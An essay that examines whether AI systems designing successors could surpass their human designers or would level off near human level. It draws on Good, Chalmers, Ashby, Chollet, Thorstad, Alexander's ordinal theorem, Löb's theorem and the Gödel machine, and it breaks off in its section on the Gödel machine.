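# Can a more intelligent agent raise the capability of a less intelligent one, and does this imply a ceiling near human level?

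## The argument for a ceiling and what it assumes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable system, which then helps build one more capable still. It was a thought experiment for decades, but AI companies now treat it as a practical matter. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic describes handing a growing share of its development work to its Claude models, and adds that no system can yet design its own successor unaided.

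Some writers expect self-improving AI to far surpass human ability, but another argument leads to a much lower estimate. Helping a weaker agent approach one's own level looks easier than making an agent that exceeds it. For example, a competent piano teacher may train competent pianists year after year and never a virtuoso. If the designers of AI are in the teacher's position, self-improving AI might level off near their own ability.

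### Good's argument

The optimistic case goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The version usually cited is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that what he called an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

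The argument is very short and relies heavily on the definition. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the missing steps. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it.

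Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses its makers. He spent much of the paper on how to build one, drawing on a theory of how groups of neurons in the brain hold memory and meaning, and he expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. He was also optimistic about the cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a man would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that double the cost would buy ultraintelligence. His guess implies that going from matching people to far exceeding them would cost no more than matching them in the first place, whereas believers in a ceiling think the cost becomes prohibitive at exactly that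 step.

### The terms

*Capability* means how well an agent performs on a stated range of tasks. A *designer* is the agent, team or process that builds, trains or teaches another agent. A *successor* is the system a designer produces, which may be a modified version of the designer. *Lifting* is raising a weaker agent's capability to a level no higher than the designer's. *Surpassing* is producing an agent more capable than its designer.

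Good considered both. He wanted his machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and the machine could later teach the instructor rapidly. The second kind of teaching, in which a stronger agent teaches a weaker one, is lifting. It could work very well even if no machine ever built a better machine.

Writers disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the phrase "recursive self-improvement" applies. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where they do none, and includes processes whose gains soon stop. The broad sense is more useful here because a definition that required the process to succeed would settle the question in advance. It still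 requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026), so using AI to write a laboratory's press releases does not qualify.

The designer also doesn't have to be a single mind. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the whole research system as the thing that improves: the AI models, the human researchers, the computers, the test procedures, and the organisations that deploy new models.

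### The objection

Spelled out, the case for a ceiling runs as follows.

1. A more capable agent can often lift a less capable one.
2. Lifting is easier than surpassing.
3. So success at lifting does not show that surpassing is possible.
4. The first designers of AI are people.
5. So self-improving AI may stop near the level of those people.

The second step is plausible. A designer improving a weaker agent can demonstrate the right answer and recognise a wrong one, and it knows the target is attainable because it has already reached it. But a designer trying to surpass itself has no example to copy, and may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a mistaken one.

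Parts of this argument have circulated for a long time. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that after half a century of failed attempts, the hope of building a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". An online essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, lists teaching among the feedback loops that run into a limiting factor, which for teaching is human intelligence. Yang (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, describes the capabilities of language models as capped by their human creators in three ways: the models learn inefficiently from small specialised sources, they depend on a finite stock of human writing, and their training methods are those that human researchers happened to find. Yang treats these caps as engineering problems and tries to overcome all three. *Measuring the intelligence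 of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument that under certain assumptions no system can design a more intelligent one, though it allows that designers who collaborate might do so.

Chalmers came closest to stating the full conclusion, which he raised as a possible reply to his own argument. An opponent might grant that much higher intelligence is possible but hold that the limits on our capacity to create it lie "at just the point" of human level. Chalmers saw little prior plausibility in this. Human level is one point on a long scale, and it would be a strange coincidence if the ability to build minds ended exactly there.

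Chalmers's complaint that a ceiling near human level would be a coincidence works against some versions of the objection, but not against the principle that *no* designer, at any level, can surpass itself. Under that principle, the ceiling sits at the level of the first designer, and the first designers of AI happen to be human. But a single clear case of a designer surpassing itself in the relevant ability refutes the principle. A believer in the ceiling can retreat to the milder principle that surpassing is merely harder. That is much easier to defend, but it doesn't determine where progress stops, so Chalmers's complaint applies in full again.

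### The successor curve

Let c be a designer's capability, and let f(c), the successor curve, be the capability of the best successor that designer can build with given resources. Chalmers defines the same function for any capacity G, writing G′(x) for the highest level of G that a system x can create. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also describes self-improvement as a function from one generation's capability to the next, with computing power, data, energy and capital as further inputs.

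Where f(c) is greater than c, a designer can surpass itself. Where f(c) is below c, it can only lift others. A ceiling exists where the curve falls to f(c) = c and stays at or below it from there on. The last condition is there because a curve might touch the line f(c) = c and then climb away again, which would be an obstacle and no more. (A designer that is itself a computer program can always produce its equal by copying its own files. For such a designer the curve can lie along the line but never below it. The examples that follow leave copying aside.)

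Take a scale on which a skilled human scores 100, and suppose that

f(c) = 40 + 0.7c.

In the formula 40 + 0.7c, where c is the designer's capability, the 40 can be read as what the available resources contribute regardless of the designer, and the 0.7 as the rate at which the designer's own ability carries over. People at 100 can build a system at 110, which can build one at 117, which can build one at about 122. The sequence levels off where c = 40 + 0.7c, which gives c = 40/0.3, or about 133.3. In general, a line a + bc with b between 0 and 1 has its ceiling at a/(1 − b).

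A designer at 200 on the same curve could not have come from this process, but if one arrived by some other route, its best successor would score 40 + 140 = 180. The designer could raise a person or a machine from 100 to 180, but it could not improve on itself.

Change the 0.7 to 0.9 and the ceiling moves from 133 to 400. Replace the formula with f(c) = 1.1c and there is no ceiling, since every designer can build a successor a tenth better than itself. Each generation then looks like this, to the nearest whole number:

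| Generation | 40 + 0.7c | 40 + 0.9c | 1.1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| 2 | 117 | 157 | 121 |
| 3 | 122 | 181 | 133 |
| 5 | 128 | 223 | 161 |
| 10 | 132 | 295 | 259 |
| 20 | 133 | 364 | 673 |
| Ceiling | 133 | 400 | none |

Under all three formulas, a designer at 100 can build something better than itself, so it can presumably also lift a weaker system from 50 to 90. Because lifting works whether the ceiling is low, high or absent, we can't use it to tell where a ceiling is.

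Knowing that an agent has built one successor more capable than itself does not locate the ceiling either. The first and third curves give the same first successor, 110, although one process is nearly finished and the other will never end. The second curve has a ceiling, but it stays ahead of the curve without one for twelve generations before falling behind. The three curves differ in how the *gain* changes as the designers get better, and one generation is not enough to determine that.

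The curve also shows how much of Good's argument is sound. Suppose that a better designer can always build a better best successor, so that the curve rises all the way, and that people at level h can build a machine at a higher level M = f(h). Since M is above h, f(M) is above f(h), which is M. The machine can therefore build one better than itself, and the same step applies to every later machine. Chalmers's chain of reasoning is valid on these assumptions and gives an endless series of better machines. It does not establish an explosion, because the series 110, 117, 122 and so on is also endless but never reaches 134. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving". To show that the improvement is unbounded, Good needs a further premise about the size of the gains, which Chalmers calls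 the proportionality thesis. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, disputes Good's "unquestionably" because his argument lacks this premise. How fast the gains arrive is a separate question.

The curve is defined "with given resources", so its ceiling can move when resources change. If a bigger budget raises the 40 to 60, the first curve's ceiling rises from 133 to 200 with no change in how well ability carries over. A new method can also raise the ceiling. Burtsev models a research programme whose opportunities run out as it nears a frontier, but warns against treating that frontier as a final ceiling, because a new architecture or scientific advance may push it outwards. A stall under one budget and one set of methods is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, and progress while budgets are growing is weak evidence against one.

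### Three claims, and what would test them

The case for a ceiling near human level bundles together three claims that could each be true or false.

1. Lifting works.
2. Surpassing is harder than lifting.
3. The ceiling lies near human level.

Testing the first claim requires experiments in which a stronger agent teaches a weaker one, with AI systems or people in either role. The weaker agent should improve more than it would have by practising alone for the same time. It should also keep the improvement after the teacher is gone, because an agent that does better only with the teacher's help has not acquired the capability.

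The second claim is about the resources needed to build a system. The ideal test would compare what the same designer needs to build a system slightly less capable than itself and one slightly more capable. Nobody runs exactly that experiment, but two kinds of cases come close: weak teachers training strong students, and systems improving by practice against a *verifier*, meaning anything that checks an answer without having produced it, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. If a designer can surpass itself only where a verifier is available, that supports the claim and helps to explain it. The claim could be true even if there is no ceiling. On the curve f(c) = 1.1c, a designer at 100 might need a hundred times as many resources to build a system at 110 as to build one at 90, and the process would still never stop.

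The third claim matters most, and evidence for it is the hardest to get. Testing it would require several generations in which AI systems do a real share of the designing, and a measurement of how good each generation is *as a designer*, with resources held roughly constant. Gains that shrank towards zero would suggest a ceiling, and their pattern would suggest where it lies. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) calls for much the same data, including the time and resources each generation took, and cautions that improvement over a few generations does not establish that the process will keep accelerating. A ceiling far above human level could also go undetected for a long time. In the table, the process with a ceiling of 400 is still gaining about 11 points a generation at its tenth step.

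Ord lists several places where self-improvement might saturate: the limits of intelligence itself, of what the available matter and energy can support, of silicon chips, of neural networks, of training data, and of the starting system. Most of these have no particular connection with human ability. The exceptions are training data, since so much of it is human writing, and the starting system, since people build it. A defender of the near-human ceiling should therefore focus on these two. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) raises a separate doubt, that there is enough headroom past the human level for exponential improvement. But that doubt applies to any mind, however it was made, whereas the objection from lifting and surpassing concerns limits that come from the designer.

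"Human level" is ambiguous in the third claim because it could mean the level of one person or of the whole group that designs the first system. The first designers of a modern AI system are hundreds of specialists with computers, software libraries and earlier published research. If capability means what such a laboratory can do, the first designers are far more capable than any one person, and a process that stalled at their level would still produce single systems as capable as a whole research organisation. Someone who expects AI to level off "near its designers" may therefore be predicting a much stronger machine than they think.

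### One number for capability

Capability is not a single number, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Ord distinguishes two problems. People disagree about what intelligence is, and so about how to weigh one ability against another. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems, it would still be unclear how to assign numbers to the ranks. Chess illustrates the second problem. Programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raised the same problem for intelligence, noting that exponential growth becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

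The idea of a ceiling is largely independent of the scale used, because the ceiling is the level at which the best successor is no better than its designer, and that depends only on ranking. Rescaling the scores in the worked example would not enable the designer that scored 133 to produce a better successor. But whether 133 is "near" 100 depends on what the points mean. If the ablest person who ever lived scores 105, then 133 is far outside human experience, but if that person scores 200, the ceiling is lower than some people. The third claim therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on the scale. Chalmers supplies two serviceable reference points, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. A process that reached the first and stopped well short of the second would have stopped near human level in a sense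 that most people could accept.

The first problem, the choice of abilities, is more troublesome. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) asks whether that makes it more intelligent than the engineers who created it. Measured by chess ability, it clearly surpasses them. But AlphaZero cannot design anything, so it cannot continue the chain by building a successor, and its success gives no evidence about whether the engineers could build a better engineer.

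For the question of a ceiling, then, the c in f(c) has to be the ability to design AI systems, or something that rises and falls with it. Chalmers avoids relying on a general notion of intelligence by recasting his argument around one capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability. He then asks separately which other capacities rise with it. Burtsev takes a fixed set of research tasks, records how far the cost of doing each to a fixed standard has fallen, and averages the logarithms of those falls. He calls the result a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence. On either approach, different abilities may have different ceilings. Systems might become far better than people at designing AI but stay ordinary at judging a poem or settling a quarrel, or they might stop improving at AI design while surpassing every human at mathematics.

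## Must a designer be smarter than what it designs?

The simplest reason to expect a ceiling is the old belief that no maker can produce anything greater than itself. Proponents of the Argument from Design, which infers God's existence from the order in nature, take it as self-evident that a thing cannot show more design than its designer put into it. People later applied the same belief to computers, claiming that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put in. If that were true of intelligence, AI could never surpass the people who build it.

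### Programs that outplay their authors

In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby concluded that a machine can outplay its designer, provided the designer builds it to learn from its own experience. Such a machine has in effect two designers, the person who built it and the surroundings it gets information from, so it can end up with more design than the person supplied.

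Ashby (1956) argued in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* that a machine can surpass its designer. He imagined a critic objecting that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, "so it can do no more than he can". He replied that a medieval engineer might have said the same about strength, because nobody gets more work out of levers and pulleys than they put in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal keeps every wheel in a factory turning without breaking any law of physics, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

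Ashby thought engineers could amplify intelligence in the same way, because he regarded solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Suppose an employer who needs a plumber knows two and chooses Green. Choosing between two options is one bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, so the employer's one bit of selection has led to more than fifteen bits by the secretary.

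The extra selection must have a source, as the stoker's energy comes from the coal. In this example the source is whoever compiled the directory. Ashby's machine, the Homeostat, got it by trial and error. Its four interacting boxes of components switched from one random setting to another, out of about 300,000, until four needles came to rest at the centre. Ashby had specified that result without knowing which settings would produce it.

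Blind trial is slow, though. One of Ashby's examples is an equation of 13 symbols, with 50 possibilities for each. That makes 50¹³ strings, and a machine testing a billion per second would need nearly 400,000 years to try them all. A designer can use this method to surpass itself only if it can specify a good answer in advance and has some way to keep the search short.

Learning programs like Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM score possible moves by features such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, they adjust the weight of each feature to fit the record of games won and lost. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play these programs were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the endgame.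 He took this as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Samuel published a refutation in the same journal later that year, insisting that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He objected mainly to Wiener's alarm about machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel praised a different paper of Wiener's as level-headed and noted that Wiener saw no great harm in computers there, unlike in the 1960 article.

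The two men could both be right about checkers. Samuel supplied the rules, the features and the learning procedure, but the program learned the final weights and played better than he could. Its skill followed from his instructions much as a theorem follows from axioms, and a person can write down axioms without knowing all the theorems. So a maker does not always have to be better than what it makes, and later programs that learned by playing against themselves have beaten their programmers by far wider margins. But a checkers program cannot write checkers programs, so a designer might still have to be better at designing than anything it designs.

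### A maker with no intelligence at all

Evolution is a counterexample whose product *can* design things. Natural selection has no intelligence or foresight, yet it produced people. Chalmers argues that if a process without foresight could produce human-level intelligence, then people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

Evolution did produce human intelligence, but inferring from this how hard intelligence is to produce is shaky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, commenting on Chalmers's paper, pointed to a selection effect. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to on nearly all the others, so our existence doesn't tell us how difficult it was. Octopuses are better evidence, because they became fairly intelligent on a separate branch of the tree of life, and we could be here to ask the question even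 if they hadn't. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously but gave it a secondary role, relying mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail.

Hall drew a different lesson from evolution. Many AI programs stall because each structure they build enlarges the space of further structures to search. Evolution continued past single-celled life despite the same problem, so Hall concluded that some mechanism must keep its search manageable. Engineers who found that mechanism could perhaps use it.

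We can't learn much about the successor curve from this. Natural selection operated across a whole planet for billions of years. In the formula 40 + 0.7c, its results come entirely from the resource term, the 40. Evolution therefore shows that this term can be large, but it gives no information about the 0.7.

### One brain or a civilisation

Neither counterexample rules out the narrower claim that no *individual* mind can design a better mind. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued for this claim in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. If people do build superhuman AI, Chollet wrote, civilisation as a whole will have built it, with its books, computers and mathematics and the work of countless people. Each AI will then be one more contributor to that civilisation.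 Chollet asked whether such an AI could develop one greater than itself and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also argued publicly against self-improving machines in 2021.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that Chollet's argument needs something like the premise that if a civilisation has put great effort into a problem and reached a certain level, no agent can get much further alone. Go is a counterexample. Players had built up and handed down a vast knowledge of the game, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. Someone who thinks the premise fails for Go but holds for building AI has to explain the difference.

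Yudkowsky also cited a chess game, Kasparov versus the World, in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He concluded that human minds often don't combine very efficiently.

The chess game is weak evidence because thousands of people can hardly divide up a single move, whereas building an AI system involves chips, data, code and many experiments, which different people can work on at the same time. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, but it has the same limitation as Samuel's program. The rules of Go determine who has won, while a designer has no equally easy and exact way to tell which of two AI systems is more capable.

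The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, agreed with Chollet that individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. But he disagreed about the pace of scientific progress. He thinks science speeds up because its results become its tools, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computer simulations then help physicists. He expects this to continue as people use better tools to build better tools, without needing an artificial genius.

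Chollet's argument gives little support to a ceiling. He denied that there would be an intelligence explosion, but he held that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving and will continue to do so with the help of AI, at a "roughly linear pace". Linear growth has no upper limit.

A ceiling appears only if the designer is a single AI working without help, and hardly anyone would run AI research that way. Unlike a human genius, a program can be copied, and a laboratory can run as many copies as its computers allow, so going from one AI to a community of them is partly a matter of budget. Hall went further and claimed that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. That conclusion is hasty because, on Hall's own account, science advances partly through mavericks with unusual prejudices who try ideas that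 their colleagues dismiss. A thousand copies of one program start with the same prejudices, so they may achieve less than a thousand scientists would.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Past attempts supported those who spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy." They most often cited Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which Hall says appeared to work well and then stalled. Other programs could learn from experience only within a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Hall also remarked that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

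Hall asked whether there is a level of capability, which he called *universality*, at which a system can improve itself without limit. Being able to build one's equal does not guarantee unlimited improvement, because people might build a human-level AI, which might build another, and so on forever without any getting better. But Hall thought that the failures all came from brains and programs below the level of universality, and that the scientific community is above it, since there seems to be no limit to what science can learn. He suggested that an average person may fall just short of it.

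If Hall is right, human level is a threshold rather than a ceiling. The successor curve would lie below the line f(c) = c for chimpanzees and early programs, cross it somewhere around the level of working scientists, and stay above it. We would expect decades of disappointing programs whether human level is a threshold or a ceiling, so they do little to settle the matter.

Hall's positive case also has a gap. Scientists have kept learning with much the same brains, so the record of science is evidence that knowledge accumulates, not that learners get better at designing learners. His prediction that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers also now looks wrong, since Anthropic already gives Claude a growing share of its development work.

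### The proportionality thesis

Whether the curve stays above the line depends on how design ability grows with intelligence. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In terms of the successor curve, if designer a is more capable than designer b, then

f(a)/f(b) ≥ a/b.

This is the same as requiring that f(c)/c, the ratio of the successor's capability to the designer's, never falls as c rises. If people at 100 can build a system at 110, the ratio is 1.1, and every later generation must be able to build a successor at least a tenth better than itself. After n generations capability is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The formula f(c) = 1.1c satisfies the thesis, but f(c) = 40 + 0.7c does not, because its ratio falls from 1.1 at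 100 to about 1.06 at 110 and to 1 at the ceiling of about 133.

Chalmers gives his own example of how the thesis might fail, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, the series runs 110, 115.5, 118.4 and never reaches 122. On many scales that would be a ceiling near human level, so the case against such a ceiling depends heavily on the thesis.

He offered little evidence for it. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design capacity, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is one example from the very early history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. This example can't show that the relation will hold through a long series of improvements.

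The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't fix it, because it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was small.

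Thorstad also expects returns to diminish, because researchers find the easy ideas first, much as anglers catch the easy fish in a pond first. He argues that handing the research to AI would not remove the problem, since a better researcher would still be left with the harder ideas. He cites computer chips, whose capacity kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because huge increases in labour and capital offset an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research.

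These objections seriously weaken the proportionality thesis but barely affect the claim that AI can surpass people. Thorstad argues against the prediction that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Capability can also grow without limit in a process that violates the thesis. Suppose a designer of capability c can build a system of capability f(c) = c + 10. A designer at 100 then builds a system 1.1 times as capable as itself, and this ratio falls towards 1 in later generations, but each generation is still ten points better than the last.

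The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who thinks an intelligence explosion likely, pointed out that it is hard to measure thinking better separately from thinking faster. Chalmers agreed. This matters because Chalmers fell back on speed in case gains in intelligence faded. He argued that a being that did in a second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years would still be many levels beyond us. If speed counts towards capability, the fading series above need not stop short of 122, because faster hardware could keep raising it. Otherwise the ceiling remains, but it would do little to limit what the machines could accomplish.

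### Failure at the easy end

Another argument against the thesis starts from people. If design ability grew with intelligence, the most intelligent people should be good at making others more intelligent. That is only lifting, which is supposed to be easier than designing something smarter than oneself. Schooling does raise IQ scores, but even the most brilliant teachers have no method for raising average pupils to Turing's level. If able people fail at the easier task, the argument goes, there is little reason to expect more able machines to succeed at the harder one. Anyone who argues this way has to weaken the claim that lifting often works, which is the first step in the case for a ceiling.

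A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion made a related point to Chalmers, who turned it into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher we have trained to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects such an explosion, so perhaps nobody should expect Good's either. Chalmers answered that we may be unable to produce the first superteacher, that a 10% better teacher does not necessarily produce 10% better pupils, and that the brain's capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable.

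A natural reply is that software is much easier to modify than a brain. A teacher cannot copy one pupil's knowledge into another, or restore last week's version of a pupil when a lesson goes wrong. Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligence. He observes that ordinary human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible, since almost every program can be improved.

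This reply is a good one, but it involves a large concession, which is that success depends on the material as well as on the designer's intelligence. If more intelligence adds little power to improve brains, the proportionality thesis does not hold for everything an intelligent designer might work on. It can hold only for certain kinds of system, which Chalmers's formal version allows, and the evidence for it must come from those systems. Stories about gifted people, including Turing, are weak evidence for either side.

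Running on a computer does not make a mind easy to improve. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation (a program that reproduces the workings of a human brain) more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Today's AI systems fall somewhere between brains and hand-written software. Engineers set up a neural network's training process and find out afterwards what it has learned, so their work is somewhat like teaching. Unlike teachers, though, they can copy a network, train the copies in different ways and keep the one that tests best. How much this helps depends on the tests. A designer that can reliably tell which copy is best does not have to be as capable as that copy, just as Samuel could see who had won a game of checkers that he could not have won himself.

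## What theorems say about building a successor

An engineer who tests a thousand copies of a network and keeps the best one has good evidence about that copy, but no proof. Several logicians have studied what a designer could build if it required proof, and their results come closest to a rigorous case for a ceiling. Others have looked for limits in the theories of information, learning and computation. Yampolskiy (2015), for example, analysed how limits on computation restrict self-improving software. The mathematics is not in dispute, so the case for a ceiling depends on whether the assumptions fit the AI systems that people actually train.

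### A designer that understands its product

The most direct result is a theorem in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, which *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) restates for a wider audience. The theorem is about highly idealised agents, each of which sits in an empty room forever and lists every mathematical fact it knows. Each agent knows only true things, it draws every logical consequence of what it knows, and some computer program could produce its entire list.

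Alexander ranks these agents by the *ordinals* they can name. Ordinals extend counting past the whole numbers, first to ω, then to ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can stand for them. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2, and one that keeps printing the programs for 0, 1, 2, and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program p is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and its ordinal |p| is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all its outputs. The rank |X| of an agent X is the smallest ordinal greater than |p| for every program p that X knows is a notation. Alexander argues that naming larger and larger ordinals takes intelligence, because any one method has a limit and the agent has to invent another to go beyond it.

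The theorem is that if X knows Y's code, and also knows that Y is truthful, then

|X| > |Y|.

In the proof, X uses Y's code to write a program P that prints every notation Y would name. Since X knows that Y makes no mistakes, X knows that everything P prints is a notation, which makes P a notation too. P's ordinal is the smallest one above everything Y can name, so it equals |Y|, and X can name it although Y can't. X never has to run P, so the result holds even if simulating Y would take far more computation than X has.

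A decreasing sequence of ordinals must also end. Someone counting down from ω must first jump to some whole number, say a million, and then has at most a million steps left. If each agent in a chain builds the next one alone, knowing the new agent's code and that it is truthful, rank falls at every step, so the chain must end. Alexander calls this a Knight-Darwin law for AI, after the biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever if every generation has only one parent.

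If two parent agents each write half of a child's code and keep their halves secret, the theorem applies to neither parent, because neither knows the full code. But if a single earlier agent built both parents, and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child still ranks below that ancestor. A community of copies of one AI would therefore not obviously avoid this limit.

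If its assumptions hold, the theorem establishes the strict principle that no designer can surpass itself, but they don't hold for people who train neural networks. Engineers have the network's code, in the form of the numbers that define it, but they don't know that the network is truthful. Language models make many false statements, and even if one never did, its engineers could check only a sample of its answers.

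A designer can easily build something of higher rank than itself. For example, a designer who knows only what follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic can type the much stronger axioms of set theory into a theorem-proving program. If those axioms are true, the program can name far larger ordinals than its designer can. The theorem allows this because it limits only programs whose output the designer can prove to be true, and this designer can't prove that.

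The ranking is also a poor guide to general capability. Alexander acknowledges that a child may be faster and better at solving problems than its parent yet rank below it, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure.

### The Löbian obstacle

Alexander's theorem, applied to an agent and an exact copy of itself, gives |X| > |X|, which is impossible. An agent that knows its own code therefore cannot also know that it is truthful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a closely related problem in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their set-up, in which each agent may build a successor only after proving that this will achieve a certain goal.

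The designer cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, because it cannot predict them. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched and could conclude that the search aimed at winning. Similarly, a designer that insists on proof must prove in general that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.

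Suppose that both agents use the same proof system T, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The designer then has to prove □φ → φ within T, for every statement φ that might matter. Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes this nearly useless:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. If T could prove this for every statement S, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

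The proof uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ, and so it would prove φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T therefore proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

A designer of this kind can fully approve a successor only if it uses a weaker proof system, one that T can prove reliable. That successor can approve only something weaker still. The designer cannot fully approve even an exact copy of itself, although the copy is equally capable. The obstacle is the lack of a guarantee rather than a limit on the successor's capability, though it resembles the asymmetry between lifting and surpassing in that an agent can vouch for those below it but not for its equals.

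Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle, each of which gives something up. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what an agent may assert, and makes the problem manageable by allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean putting part of its code off limits. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) restricts the environment instead, and shows that certain agents can approve successors like themselves when they can prove some convenient properties of that environment. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the agents' beliefs. The agents have strong evidence for what they believe and never believe contradictory things, but they don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem no longer follows.

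A more radical option is to give up proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that make a best guess and revise it when given a new argument. It suggests, without proof, that such estimators could plausibly trust themselves. *Understanding Trust* cautions that in all these schemes a desirable property will seldom pass from agent to successor by itself, so an argument for trust has to cover the whole design.

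AI companies approve a new model after testing it, without requiring proofs, so the obstacle does not stop them from building a better one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that they would gain little from proofs about the outside world, because such proofs start from assumed probabilities and are no more reliable than ordinary statistics. The obstacle matters more to anyone who wants certainty that the hundredth successor will still pursue the first designer's goals.

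### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, shows that a program can improve itself even if it must first prove that each change helps. One part of the program acts in the world, using any ordinary policy. Another part searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of the program would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. When it finds one, the machine installs the new code, which may replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

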